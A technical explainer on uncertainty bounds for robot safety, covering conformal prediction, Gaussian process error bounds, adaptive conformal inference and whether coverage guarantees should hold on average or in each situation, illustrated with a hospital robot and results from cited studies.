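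Each added function weakens the guarantee against regions that are far too large. With 60 groups, the upper limit on coverage for wet floors exceeds 100%, so it no longer rules out such regions. With as many independent functions as data points, the fitted margin can pass through every error exactly, including any trial value for the new stop, so the region contains every outcome. Ordinary quantile regression leaves out the new stop, but in simulations by Gibbs and co-authors, its coverage was noticeably too low with 50 to 100 functions per 1,000 data points.

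For very rich sets, such as all smooth functions of speed, the method adds a penalty for complicated margins. Coverage then differs from the target by an amount that depends on the penalty and on $f$, but the engineers can estimate that amount. In one simulated example with two local weightings, the estimates matched the measured coverage. The engineers might learn that coverage around 1 m/s is 86%, but they couldn't guarantee 90% at every speed.

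The engineers also have to know which functions matter. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) lists this as a drawback of the method, along with its large prediction regions, which are partly due to the stronger guarantee. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends the approach to functions of both the situation and the outcome, which would include groups such as the contact modes of a peg. Its bound on the coverage error grows with the number of groups and is larger for rare groups.

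### Error bounds for a robot arm's candidate actions

Conformalised quantile regression is the simplest of these methods to add to a robot because it needs only one extra model and one constant. *SentryVLA* (Lyu, Chen and Beksi, 2026) applied it to vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot commands. The main test used π0, a model that can generate different commands from the same images because it starts from random noise.

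The group wanted to know how far each command is from what a human expert would do. They sampled ten candidate commands at each moment of recorded demonstrations and measured the distance $d$ between each candidate and the expert's command, leaving out the gripper. They trained a second model $f$ to predict the 90% quantile of this distance and set a constant $q$ by calibration. The bound for a candidate is $f(x) + q$, where $x$ describes the candidate and the network's internal state.

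On held-out demonstrations of ten simulated tasks, the uncalibrated bound was correct for 89.4% of candidates and the calibrated bound for 90.0%. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to these data because it assumes exchangeable samples, and moments from one demonstration resemble each other more than they resemble moments from a new one. The measured coverage suggests that violating this assumption did little harm.

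At run time, the robot samples ten candidates and executes the one with the lowest bound. The table gives the success rates over 30 trials of each task:

| How the robot picks its command | Success rate |
|---|---|
| First candidate | 56% |
| Random candidate | 57% |
| Average of all ten | 66% |
| Lowest predicted distance from the expert | 73% |

The improvement over the first candidate is much larger than chance would explain. The seven-point advantage over averaging is less certain, because its standard error is nearly four points if the trials are independent.

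The conformal correction did not contribute to this improvement, because it adds the same $q$ to every candidate and so cannot change their order, as Lyu and colleagues note. The success rates therefore show that the learned quantile is useful for ranking, but they do not test the guarantee. The guarantee also covers one sampled candidate, and Lyu and colleagues do not claim that it holds for the selected one (see "How a planner's own choices weaken the guarantee").

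Even a correct bound limits only how far the model's command is from one expert's command. Across demonstrations, experts' commands differed from each other by 0.272 on average, more than the 0.158 between the model and the expert. A command can therefore be far from the recorded one and still be good.

Lyu and co-authors also tested the method on a real robot arm, with changes in lighting, camera angle and clutter. Over 720 runs of two tasks, selecting by predicted distance consistently did better than the default, and it did about as well as averaging or better. A separate monitor pauses the robot when the network's internal state looks unusual. At the edge of the arm's workspace, the default controller triggered the arm's protective stop in all 20 trials. With the monitor, the controller triggered the stop in 4 trials, and the monitor paused the arm first in the other 16. The monitor has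 no coverage guarantee, because the group chose its threshold from validation runs.

### Regions that follow a measured feature of the environment

*When Environments Shift* aims for the stronger guarantee of coverage in the particular environment the robot is in. It assumes the robot can measure a feature that describes how the environment has changed, such as traffic density, visibility or, in a hospital, how crowded the corridor is.

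The group trains a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into realistic samples, to generate prediction errors for any value of this feature. The robot measures the feature for a short time, then generates synthetic errors for the measured value and uses them as its calibration set. As in the calibration of whole runs, the score is the largest normalised error, here taken over all time steps and all other agents.

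Synthetic errors may differ from real ones, so the group adds a correction $\Delta$ to the quantile $q$. If $\sigma_\tau$ is the usual error size for a given prediction, the radius is

$$C_\tau = \sigma_\tau\,(q + \Delta) .$$

Suppose we could pair real scores with synthetic ones that differ from them by at most ε. Whenever the synthetic score is at most $q$, the real one is at most $q + \varepsilon$, so a correction of $\Delta = \varepsilon$ is enough. With $\sigma_\tau = 0.1$ m, $q = 2$ and ε = 0.5, the correction increases the radius from 20 to 25 cm.

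This guarantee assumes that ε is known, so it doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem. In practice, the group estimates ε from some data recorded in the environment. If an environment has no data, they use recordings from the most similar environments. The guarantee therefore fails if the estimate is too small or if errors change abruptly between neighbouring environments.

In tests with a 90% target, the planner ran in a simulated two-lane corridor with two moving obstacles. The ten test environments differed in where the obstacles were heading, and the measured feature was the obstacles' average sideways speed. The diffusion model's training data came from only five of the ten environments.

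With a single fixed calibration set, a plan made once at the start often violated the safety distance. Using synthetic errors without the correction still led to some violations. With the correction, the robot was almost always safe, and the regions reached the target coverage in all ten environments, including five new to the model. The robot collided less often when it replanned at every step, even where coverage was poor, so safe runs with replanning are weak evidence that the regions were right.

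The environments changed gradually along one measured feature, which suits the method. If pedestrians became less predictable for a reason that didn't affect their sideways speed, the robot would generate errors for the wrong environment. The method also doesn't yet handle changes the robot itself causes, such as people reacting to its plan.

Speed may be a problem too. Planning alone takes about 42 milliseconds per step. With 500 to 1,000 synthetic errors, the total stays under half a second, which the group considers fast enough. But the simulated robot moves in steps of an eighth of a second, so to keep up it would need to sample faster or reuse its regions for several steps.

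## Error bounds that hold at every state, given assumptions about the dynamics

The margins described so far come from measured errors, and their guarantees hold on average. Control engineers also use an older method that bounds the error at every state at once. They assume the robot's true dynamics cannot change too abruptly between similar states. This assumption rules out the second hospital in the impossibility proof, where braking is erratic in one narrow range of speeds.

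### A limit on the rate of change

The simplest such assumption is a Lipschitz constant, a number $L$ that limits how fast a function $f$ can change:

$$|f(x) - f(x')| \le L\,|x - x'| \quad \text{for all } x, x' .$$

Suppose the engineers know that the hospital robot's braking distance on a dry floor rises by at most 200 cm for each additional m/s of speed, and that a single measurement is off by at most 2 cm. They measure 60 cm at 0.8 m/s. At 0.9 m/s the braking distance is then at most 60 + 2 + 200 × 0.1 = 82 cm. One measurement gives a limit at every speed this way, without using probability.

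The robot can use this limit to explore safely. If it has to stop within 85 cm, it may drive at up to 0.915 m/s, because 62 + 200 × 0.115 = 85. It tries 0.9 m/s, measures a stopping distance of 76 cm, and may now drive at up to 0.935 m/s. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) builds the LoSBO algorithm on this rule and proves that the algorithm never tries an unsafe setting if $L$ and the noise limit are correct.

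With $L$ = 100 instead of 200, the rule would have allowed 1.03 m/s after the first measurement. A robot that decelerates evenly needs about 1 m to stop from that speed, so it would have hit the wall.

### Gaussian process regression

Repeating a measurement doesn't improve the Lipschitz limit much, because each reading may still be off by 2 cm. Gaussian process regression averages out noise and also returns an uncertainty for each prediction. The engineers first choose a kernel $k(x,x')$, which describes how strongly the function's values at two points are related. A common choice is

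$$k(x,x') = s^2 \exp\left(-\frac{(x-x')^2}{2\ell^2}\right),$$

where $s$ is the typical size of the function and the length-scale $\ell$ sets how quickly the relation fades with distance. Given measurements $y$ with noise variance λ, the prediction and its variance are

$$\mu(x) = k_x^\top (K+\lambda I)^{-1} y, \qquad \sigma^2(x) = k(x,x) - k_x^\top (K+\lambda I)^{-1} k_x .$$

The matrix $K$ contains the kernel values between the measured points, and the vector $k_x$ contains those between $x$ and the measured points.

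In robot control, $f$ is usually the error of a physical model, so the software only has to learn what the model leaves out. Suppose the engineers choose $s$ = 10 cm and $\ell$ = 0.2 m/s for the error in predicted braking distance, and the noise has a standard deviation of 2 cm. After one measurement at 0.8 m/s, σ is 2.0 cm at that speed, 5.0 cm at 0.9 m/s and 9.9 cm at 1.2 m/s. The last value is close to the initial 10 cm because the measurement gives little information about the error at such a different speed.

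### One multiplier for all states

The standard deviation σ describes the uncertainty at one point at a time, and only if the kernel is right. For a guarantee, engineers multiply it by a factor β that is large enough for the whole range of states:

$$P\big(|f(x) - \mu(x)| \le \beta\,\sigma(x) \ \text{for all } x\big) \ge 1-\delta .$$

Srinivas and co-authors proved the first bound of this form in 2010, and Chowdhury and Gopalan improved it in 2017. Their multiplier is

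$$\beta = B + R\sqrt{2\,(\gamma + 1 + \ln(1/\delta))} .$$

- $B$ is an upper limit on the function's complexity, measured by its norm in the reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), the space of functions that belongs to the kernel. A function has a large norm if it is large or varies quickly compared with the kernel.
- $R$ describes the size of the noise.
- γ is the maximum information gain, the most that this number of measurements could reveal about the function.

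The information gain is hard to compute and makes β larger than necessary. Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021), in *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, replaced it with a quantity computed from the measurements actually taken. Jagdt, Menn and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features*, give a similar formula:

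$$\beta = B + \frac{R}{\sqrt{\lambda}}\sqrt{2\ln\left(\frac{1}{\delta}\sqrt{\det\left(I + K/\lambda\right)}\right)} .$$

With $B$ = 2, $R$ = 2 cm and δ = 0.01, β is 5.5 after one measurement at 0.8 m/s and 5.9 after 20 measurements at that speed. The error bounds βσ are then:

| Speed | After 1 measurement at 0.8 m/s | After 20 measurements at 0.8 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 m/s | 10.8 cm | 2.6 cm |
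| 0.9 m/s | 27.7 cm | 28.0 cm |
| 1.2 m/s | 54.8 cm | 58.7 cm |

The extra measurements tighten the bound a lot at 0.8 m/s but slightly loosen it at the other speeds, because β grows with the data. The bound at 1.2 m/s is useless, since a norm of at most 2 already implies that the model's error is never above $B s$ = 20 cm.

*On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (Teutsch, Molodchyk and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of this waste by treating missing data and measurement noise separately. After one measurement, its bound at 1.2 m/s is about 20 cm for missing data plus about 2 cm for noise. At 0.8 m/s it is no tighter than the older bound. The method also covers other kinds of noise, including noise for which engineers know only the variance, but it still requires a known $B$.

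### What the 99% refers to

In these bounds, the function is fixed, and the probability comes from the noise in the measurements. If the engineers could repeat the data collection many times, at least 99% of the data sets would give a bound that holds at every speed. A marginal guarantee of 99%, by contrast, allows one stop in a hundred to fall outside the bound.

A bound that holds at every state also holds at whichever state the planner picks, even if the planner tends to pick states with optimistic predictions. Engineers also don't have to add up failure probabilities over time steps, because one data set determines whether the bound holds at every step.

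However, the bound covers only $f$. Individual stops also vary at random, and the engineers have to allow for that variation separately. If the robot cannot tell a wet floor from a dry one, the difference between them also counts as noise.

Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche (2019), in *Uniform Error Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression with Application to Safe Control*, avoid the norm by assuming that $f$ is itself a random draw from the Gaussian process. Their proof covers the state space with a fine grid, bounds the error at every grid point using the normal distribution, and extends the result to the points in between with Lipschitz constants. Without the small correction for the points in between, the multiplier is

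$$\sqrt{2\ln(M/\delta)},$$

where $M$ is the number of grid points. For their robot arm with four state components, the formula allows about $10^{35}$ grid points, but because of the logarithm the multiplier is only about 13. This guarantee is again partly an average, since its probability also covers the functions that the process could have produced. For one particular robot, it is only as good as the assumption that the robot's dynamics are a typical draw.

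### Planning and exploring with the bound

Lederer and colleagues tested their bound on a simulated arm with two joints. The controller learned the arm's unknown dynamics from 81 measurements and used its prediction to cancel them. Their theorem guarantees with 99% probability that the tracking error shrinks until it is at most the model's error bound divided by $k_c\sqrt{\lambda_c^2+1}$, where $k_c$ and $\lambda_c$ are controller settings. With their values of 7 and 1, this limit is about a tenth of the model's error bound. In the simulation, the joints converged to the desired path. They assumed that the Lipschitz constant of the arm's dynamics was known, and they describe the bound as rather conservative in a simpler test.

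Model predictive control uses the bound to set a minimum distance from obstacles that grows with each predicted step. Suppose the model is wrong by at most 1 cm per step, and any existing deviation grows by at most 10% per step. The deviation is then at most 1 cm after one step, 1.1 × 1 + 1 = 2.1 cm after two and 13.6 cm after nine. With a larger error bound, the required distance soon exceeds the free space around the robot, and the planner can't find a path that satisfies it.

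In a 2021 paper, Fiedler and co-authors simulated a mass on a spring with an unknown friction term, known at first only to lie between −7 and 7. After 100 measurements, the planner could use a much larger set of allowed states with the learned bound (δ = 0.001) than with the initial range. The existing controller kept all its guarantees with 99.9% probability. But they had generated the friction term from the same kernel they used for learning, with a known norm of 2, so both assumptions were true by construction.

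Exact Gaussian process regression is slow on large data sets because its computing time grows with the cube of the number of measurements. Jagdt and colleagues approximate the kernel with a fixed set of sine and cosine functions and prove a uniform error bound that includes the approximation error. They report that exploration performs about as well with this faster method as with exact regression.

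The best-known algorithm for safe exploration is SafeOpt, which Sui and co-authors introduced in 2015. It searches for good controller settings by testing them on the robot, and engineers have used it to tune drone controllers. It tests only settings that are safe even in the worst case the bound allows. Among those that could improve performance or reveal more safe settings, it picks the most uncertain one. Each result tightens the bound and may show that more settings are safe.

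### Constants set by hand

A guarantee applies to a real robot only if its assumptions are true of that robot. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) collects 423 assumptions from 104 papers on control, verification and runtime monitoring. Of the labels on these assumptions, 54% concerned the mathematical model and only 8.5% concerned sensing and perception.

For Gaussian process bounds, the hardest assumption to check is the limit $B$ on the function's RKHS norm. In 2024, Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known ways of expressing this norm and found none that lets an engineer calculate $B$ from knowledge of the machine. Numerical methods applied to the function's values generally give lower limits on the norm, but the safety guarantee requires an upper limit. They also report that every SafeOpt implementation they know of sets β by hand, typically to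 2, 3 or 4, which voids the guarantee.

To see whether this matters in practice, they generated 100 functions with a norm of 10 and drew 10,000 data sets for each. With β = 2, the functions violated their bounds somewhere for an average of 27% of the data sets. The measurements came from only a quarter of the range on which they checked the bound, so much of the test was extrapolation. The standard deviation was 39 percentage points, which is possible only if at least one function violated its bound for more than 80% of its data sets. An engineer who chose β = 2 based on average performance could therefore have a robot for which the bound fails on most data sets.

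They then ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on one such function, with a nearly exact Lipschitz constant and, for the computed multipliers, δ = 0.01:

| How they set β | Runs with at least one unsafe test |
|---|---|
| By hand, β = 2 | 2,862 |
| Computed with the correct norm | 0 |
| Computed with a norm of 2.5 instead of 10 | 1,338 |

With the norm set too low, 13% of runs were unsafe, although the formula promised at most 1%.

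Setting $B$ very high is safer, but the bound may then become so wide that the robot cannot explore. How much the bound widens depends on the method. *Robust Uncertainty Bounds in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2021) compares a Gaussian process bound with one computed by optimisation, which requires a strict limit on the noise. In one example with measurements on a grid, the Gaussian process bound had an average width of 1,090 and the optimised bound 20. Doubling the assumed norm raised these widths to 2,158 and 24. If engineers can put a strict limit on the noise, they can therefore use the optimised bound and overestimate the norm without widening the bound much.

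A wrong length-scale for the kernel can also make the bounds fail. In 2021, Fiedler and colleagues used a kernel with a length-scale of 0.5 to learn functions with a length-scale of 0.2. At δ = 0.01, 6 of 50 functions violated their bounds more often than allowed, and at δ = 0.0001, 13 did. When they instead used a length-scale that was too short, no bound failed.

Underestimating the length-scale leaves the guarantee intact only if the norm bound $B$ is still large enough, because the same function can have a larger norm under a shorter length-scale. With one input, using a length-scale of 0.2 instead of 0.5 can increase the norm by a factor of up to $\sqrt{0.5/0.2} \approx 1.6$, so engineers who use the shorter length-scale should raise $B$ as well.

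### Bounds for unknown parameters and wrong models

One reply to this objection is to make the bound allow for a wrong kernel. Fiedler and colleagues' 2021 paper also proves a bound of this kind, which holds if the wrong kernel's values differ from the right one's by at most a known amount. This bound always held in the experiment with the overestimated length-scale. But its average width was about 95, compared with a noise standard deviation of 0.5, which is far too wide for a planner to use.

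In *Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications*, Capone, Lederer and Hirche (2021) instead start from a prior distribution over length-scales and use the data to compute a range that contains the true one with, say, 95% probability. They then calculate σ with the shortest length-scale in the range and enlarge β to cover the others. Like Lederer's bound, their bound requires $f$ to be a random draw from a Gaussian process.

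They tested the method on the Sarcos data set, recorded on a real robot arm with seven joints. The table gives the share of test points outside the bound:

| Training points | Single best-fitting length-scales | Range of length-scales |
|---|---|---|
| 850 | 98% | 8% |
| 5,000 | 98% | 2% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 1% |

More data hardly helped when the software used only the best-fitting length-scales. Using a range of length-scales worked much better, but this did not test the theorem, because Capone and colleagues set β to 2 by hand for both methods after finding the theoretical value too large to be practical. On a data set of house prices, 35% of the test points were outside their method's bound even with 450 training points.

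In a simulation, a controller for a one-joint arm was designed from only ten measurements to keep the tracking error below a chosen limit. The error stayed below the limit when the design used the range of length-scales, but not when it used only the best-fitting ones.

Other researchers try to estimate the norm from data. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) describes an algorithm that deliberately overestimates it, with a proof that the resulting exploration is safe. Such a proof needs its own assumptions, because no finite data set can rule out a narrow peak between two measurements.

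LoSBO's safety depends only on the Lipschitz constant $L$ and the noise limit, not on a norm, so engineers can tune β freely to speed up the search. Both constants have a physical meaning, and Lederer and colleagues note that simple physical models often give a limit on the rate of change. Measuring $L$ on the robot is harder, because the measurements have to be safe too.

Estimating the Lipschitz constant much too high is also a problem. In one simulation, the constant that Lederer and colleagues derived from the kernel was 10 to 100 times too large. This did little harm to their own bound, which multiplies the constant by a tiny grid spacing, but LoSBO multiplies it by the whole distance between settings. If $L$ were ten times too large for the hospital robot, LoSBO would let it go only about 0.01 m/s faster after the first measurement.

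Sometimes no useful Lipschitz constant exists. The grip of the robot's wheels changes within a few centimetres at the edge of a puddle, so a constant valid there would be far too large for the rest of the corridor. The engineers can learn a separate function for each kind of floor, but the robot then has to detect the puddle before it brakes.

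## Adjusting to recent errors, and the argument that averages are enough

After every stop, the hospital robot can measure whether its margin was large enough and correct it as it drives. The engineers therefore don't have to assume anything about how abruptly the grip changes at the edge of a puddle. But this method gives what *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes as a weaker guarantee, in which coverage holds on average over the stream of data, here the robot's own sequence of stops.

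### Changing the margin after every stop

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, introduced the standard method. The software keeps a working miscoverage level $\alpha_t$ alongside the target α and uses the $1-\alpha_t$ quantile of the recorded errors as the margin for stop $t$. It then sets $\text{err}_t$ to 1 if the stop exceeded the margin and to 0 if it didn't, and computes

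$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \text{err}_t) .$$

The step size γ sets how strongly the margin reacts to each stop. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.009, which widens the next margin. A stop within the margin raises $\alpha_t$ by 0.001, which narrows it. One miss cancels nine successes, so $\alpha_t$ stays level only if the robot misses once in ten stops.

When $\alpha_t$ falls below zero, the region becomes unlimited. An unlimited region cannot miss, so $\alpha_t$ cannot fall any further. Above 1 the region is empty and always misses, so $\alpha_t$ cannot rise any further either. It therefore stays between $-\gamma$ and $1+\gamma$, and adding up all the updates gives

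$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{err}_t - \alpha\right| \le \frac{\max\{\alpha_1,\,1-\alpha_1\}+\gamma}{\gamma\,T} .$$

With γ = 0.01 and a starting value of $\alpha_1 = 0.1$, the right side is $91/T$, so the share of misses is within 9.1 percentage points of the target after 1,000 stops and within 0.91 points after 10,000.

Most of this slack is on the cautious side. By the same argument, the robot never has more than $(\alpha_1+\gamma)/\gamma = 11$ misses beyond what the target rate allows, so it has at most 111 in the first 1,000 stops. It could have as few as 9 if its margins were too wide most of the time.

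The bound holds for every possible sequence of errors, and the software counts misses at the stops the planner chose, so a planner that favours optimistic predictions cannot break the bound. The bound also holds even if people react to the robot, which the pedestrian planner of Lindemann and colleagues did not allow for.

### What the long-run share of misses leaves open

The useless region from the impossibility argument, which contains either everything or nothing, also has the right share of misses in the long run.

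The adaptive method can end up close to this. Suppose the engineers recorded errors only on dry floors, and the robot moves to a ward where every error is larger than the largest recorded one. Every finite margin the method can set is too small there. Once $\alpha_t$ has dropped to zero, the next miss takes it to −0.009. The region is then unlimited for nine stops, until $\alpha_t$ is back at zero and the robot misses again. The robot misses at exactly 10% of stops, although the margin is always either too small or unlimited. Gibbs and Candès recommend adding new errors to the record, which prevents this.

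The order of the stops also matters. If one stop in ten is on a wet floor and these stops come at random, $\alpha_t$ carries no information about the next floor. With a small step size, $\alpha_t$ stays close to the level that gives the shared 12 cm margin, and coverage on wet floors remains near 27%.

The method works better when a ward stays wet all morning. The 30 cm margin that wet floors need would cover about 99% of all stops, so $\alpha_t$ has to fall from 0.10 to 0.01. Under the update rule, this takes nine more misses than the target allows if γ = 0.01, and about two more if γ = 0.05. Once the floors are dry again, $\alpha_t$ needs at least 90 stops to return to 0.10 with γ = 0.01, and at least 18 with γ = 0.05. But with γ = 0.05, three misses in a row starting from $\alpha_t$ = 0.10 make the region unlimited.

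Gibbs and Candès acknowledge that the miss rate may stay off target in some conditions. In a simplified model of a changing environment, they bound this bias by a constant times the step size γ plus the size of the changes divided by γ. A larger step is therefore better when the changes are larger.

They tested the method with γ = 0.005 on forecasts of stock market volatility. They examined twelve stocks and show four, picked because a fixed α clearly failed on them, as it did on Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. With the adaptive level, coverage over two-year windows stayed as close to 90% as it would if each hit or miss were an independent random draw. Coverage swung much more widely when they scored the raw error instead of the error relative to the forecast.

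In a second test, they predicted vote totals in about 3,000 US counties, ordered by time zone to imitate election night in 2020. Coverage with a fixed α dropped at time zone changes, while the adaptive method's coverage stayed near 90%. Both tests average over hundreds of predictions, so they reveal little about coverage in the first few after a change, when a robot is most at risk.

### A drone that dodges a frisbee

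*Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents* (Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) applies the method to robots among moving agents. A planner needs regions for several steps ahead, but it can check a six-step prediction only six steps later. The paper therefore keeps a separate $\alpha_t$ for each number of steps ahead and updates it using the prediction made that many steps earlier. It also replaces the unlimited region with one sized to the largest physically possible error, since an obstacle's acceleration in one time step is limited.

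The planner keeps the resulting radius as its distance, as in their earlier work. If it finds a solution at every step, the probability of satisfying the safety constraint, averaged over $T$ steps, is at least

$$1-\alpha-\frac{\alpha_1+\gamma}{\gamma\,T} .$$

This guarantee is weak over a short encounter. At 20 updates per second, a frisbee that flies past in two seconds gives 40 steps. With α = $\alpha_1$ = 0.05 and γ = 0.01, the guaranteed average coverage is only 80%. Prashar (2024), in *Robust Conformal Prediction for Adaptive Motion Planning Among Interactive Agents*, calls the guarantee only asymptotically valid. It actually holds at every $T$, but is useful only over a long run.

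Dixit and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations for each accepted failure rate. At a rate of 5%, the drone avoided the frisbee in every simulation where the planner found a solution. Its closest distance to the frisbee averaged 2.74, compared with 4.97 and 4.25 for two older methods, so it left less extra room. But the planner found a solution in only 80.9% of the simulations, compared with 90.3% and 97.6% for the older methods. The group attributes the missing solutions to sudden jumps in the size of the regions when the step size is too large. The theorem does not cover the simulations without a solution.

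Gibbs and Candès make the step size easier to choose in *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022). They run several step sizes in parallel and give more weight to those that have recently covered well. The frisbee simulations used this method. *Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2024) extends Dixit's regions to robots that cannot observe the full state of their surroundings. Prashar instead widens the region for a vehicle only when the vehicle behaves unlike the calibration data, by an amount that depends on the estimated change.

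### Adjusting the decision instead of the region

A prediction can be badly wrong without affecting what the robot should do, for example if it concerns a pedestrian far away. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, therefore skip the region and adjust the decision rule directly. A single number $\lambda_t$ sets how boldly the robot acts. After each decision, the software measures a loss $\ell_t$ between 0 and 1 and updates

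$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta\,(\varepsilon - \ell_t),$$

where ε is the accepted average loss and η the step size. If the loss is too high, the robot becomes more cautious. The group proves that the average loss over $t$ steps is at most

$$\varepsilon + \frac{(\lambda_1-\lambda^{\text{safe}})/\eta + K}{t} .$$

This requires a setting $\lambda^{\text{safe}}$ so cautious that, whatever happens, the average loss over $K$ steps stays within ε. Such a setting always exists for prediction regions, because a region can include every possible outcome, but it may not exist for a robot in a corridor, since people can walk into a robot that is standing still.

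It does exist for a conveyor belt, which can slow down. In one simulation, a robot picks items off a belt, and a controller adjusts the belt's speed to try to keep grasp failures to at most 5%. Over 1,000 runs, the controller kept the average failure rate within 5%, and the robot grasped about as many items as it did with a controller that knew the right speed in advance.

The group also tested a robot that crosses a busy square, using recorded pedestrians from the Stanford Drone Dataset. The planner weighs progress towards the goal against distance from people. The controller raises the weight on distance when the nearest person is closer than 2 m and lowers it otherwise. The table compares it with a planner that uses adaptive prediction regions at a 99% target:

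| Planner | Time to goal | Collision | Closest distance | Average distance to nearest person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores people | 8.6 s | yes | 0.16 m | 4.06 m |
| Adaptive regions, step size 0.1 | 24.7 s | yes | 0.79 m | 4.77 m |
| Decision controller, η = 50 | 20.0 s | yes | 0.61 m | 3.30 m |
| Decision controller, η = 100 | 17.4 s | no | 1.14 m | 3.79 m |
| Decision controller, η = 1,000 | 16.2 s | no | 1.27 m | 3.60 m |
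| Always cautious | never | no | 2.27 m | 6.29 m |

With a large enough step size, the controller was faster and safer than one that used the adaptive regions. One wrong prediction about a distant pedestrian could enlarge the regions so much that they blocked the robot's path.

The guarantee is that the average distance from people will be at least 2 m. Every planner in the table met that target, including the one that ignored people and hit someone, because a few seconds far from everyone offset the collision in the average. The guarantee therefore doesn't explain the safe runs, which seem to be due more to how quickly the controller reacted to people nearby. The comparison also uses just one video, with one start and one goal.

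Lekeufack and colleagues also describe a version that sets λ once from recorded situations, much like ordinary calibration. It guarantees an expected loss of at most ε in the next situation if that situation is exchangeable with the recorded ones, but engineers have to work out what would have happened in each recorded situation under many other values of λ.

### The case for reliability in the robot's own situation

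An old complaint about averages is that they offset one robot's errors with another's successes. Sun writes in the survey of conformal methods that a robot with a bad prediction gains nothing from the precise predictions other robots receive.

Suppose 1% of stops end in a collision at each of two hospitals. In the first, the risk is the same on every ward. In the second, all the collisions happen on one ward with a tenth of the stops, so the risk there is 10%. The difference might not matter to an insurer who pays for both hospitals, but it would matter to the patients on that ward. The complaint about averages is therefore justified when the harm is irreversible or falls on people who get none of the compensating benefit. It is weak for late deliveries by a single robot, which can make up lost time on the next trip.

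A planner also has to compare options, such as the dry and the mopped corridor. Suppose a miss delays the hospital by two minutes, and the mopped corridor is five seconds shorter than the dry one. If the planner assumes a 10% miss rate for both, the expected delay from a miss is 12 seconds in each, and it takes the mopped corridor. With the actual rates under the shared margin, 3% for the dry corridor and 73% for the mopped one, the expected delays are about 4 and 88 seconds, and the dry corridor is clearly better. Separate rates therefore matter for any choice between options that differ in reliability. But the planner only needs estimates good enough to rank the options correctly. The robot arm that picked among ten candidate commands improved through such ranking, without a guarantee for the chosen command.

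Some rare situations are also the most dangerous, and an average guarantee can leave them completely unprotected. Correcting the margin afterwards is a poor remedy when a single error is severe. If the hospital accepts one collision in 10,000 stops and uses the adaptive method with α = $\alpha_1$ = 0.0001 and γ = 0.01, the first collision pushes $\alpha_t$ to about −0.0099. It then takes about 9,900 stops to return to zero, and the region is unlimited until then. The robot meets the long-run rate because it hardly moves. For errors this rare and serious, engineers have to test the dangerous situations before deployment.

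### The case for averages

Someone who wants as few injuries as possible across the hospital should minimise the expected number of injuries, which is an average over all stops. This argument is sound when losses are comparable and add up, as with dropped items on a conveyor belt. But it supports averaging harm, and coverage does not measure harm because some misses hurt nobody. The goal of minimising total injuries also gives engineers a reason to examine situations separately, because they can reduce the total most efficiently if they know where the harmful misses occur.

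Another objection is that nobody can check the exact probability of a miss in one situation, because the answer depends on which other stops count as similar (the reference-class problem). This is a good reason not to demand a guarantee for every exact situation, but engineers can still check coverage on wet floors as a group with a few dozen test stops. The objection therefore justifies relying on the overall average only where engineers can neither identify the relevant group nor collect data from it.

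The third objection, which is supported by a mathematical theory, is that equal coverage everywhere wastes time or space, and that an operator should accept more misses in some situations than in others.

### When unequal coverage is the better choice

Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, start with what happens when the outcome falls outside the region. If an action's largest loss is $\ell^{\text{in}}$ inside the region and $\ell^{\text{out}}$ outside it, the worst possible expected loss is

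$$\ell^{\text{in}} + \alpha\,\max(\ell^{\text{out}} - \ell^{\text{in}},\, 0) .$$

For example, driving fast might have a cost of 1 inside the region and 100 outside it, where the robot would hit someone, while driving slowly has a cost of 5 in both cases. A planner that considers only the region would choose to drive fast. With α = 0.1, the formula gives 1 + 0.1 × 99 = 10.9 for driving fast and 5 for driving slowly, so the robot should drive slowly.

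They then let the coverage $t(x)$ differ between situations and require only that it average at least $1-\alpha$. Let $V_x(t)$ be the smallest worst-case expected loss that the robot can achieve in situation $x$ with coverage $t$. Under technical conditions, there is a single number $\beta \ge 0$ such that the best coverage in almost every situation minimises

$$V_x(t) - \beta\,t .$$

The number β acts as a common price for coverage, so the best assignment has more coverage where it is cheap to provide.

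For the hospital robot, this can mean less protection on wet floors. Let each centimetre of margin cost 1 unit and each miss 40 units, whatever the floor. To keep the algebra short, assume that the errors follow exponential distributions whose 90% margins are 9 cm on dry floors and 30 cm on wet ones. $V_x(t)$ is then the margin needed for coverage $t$ plus $40(1-t)$, and the best miss rate on each floor is proportional to the average error there. With 10% of stops on wet floors, the results are:

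| Assignment | Margin, dry / wet | Coverage, dry / wet | Overall coverage | Average cost per stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal coverage | 9 / 30 cm | 90% / 90% | 90% | 15.1 |
| Lowest cost | 9.8 / 17 cm | 92% / 73% | 90% | 14.5 |

The assignment with the lower loss reduces it by about 4% but nearly triples the misses on wet floors. If the penalty for a miss were 400 units instead of 40, the best coverage would be about 99% on dry floors and 97% on wet ones, but the miss rate would still be more than three times as high on wet floors as on dry ones.

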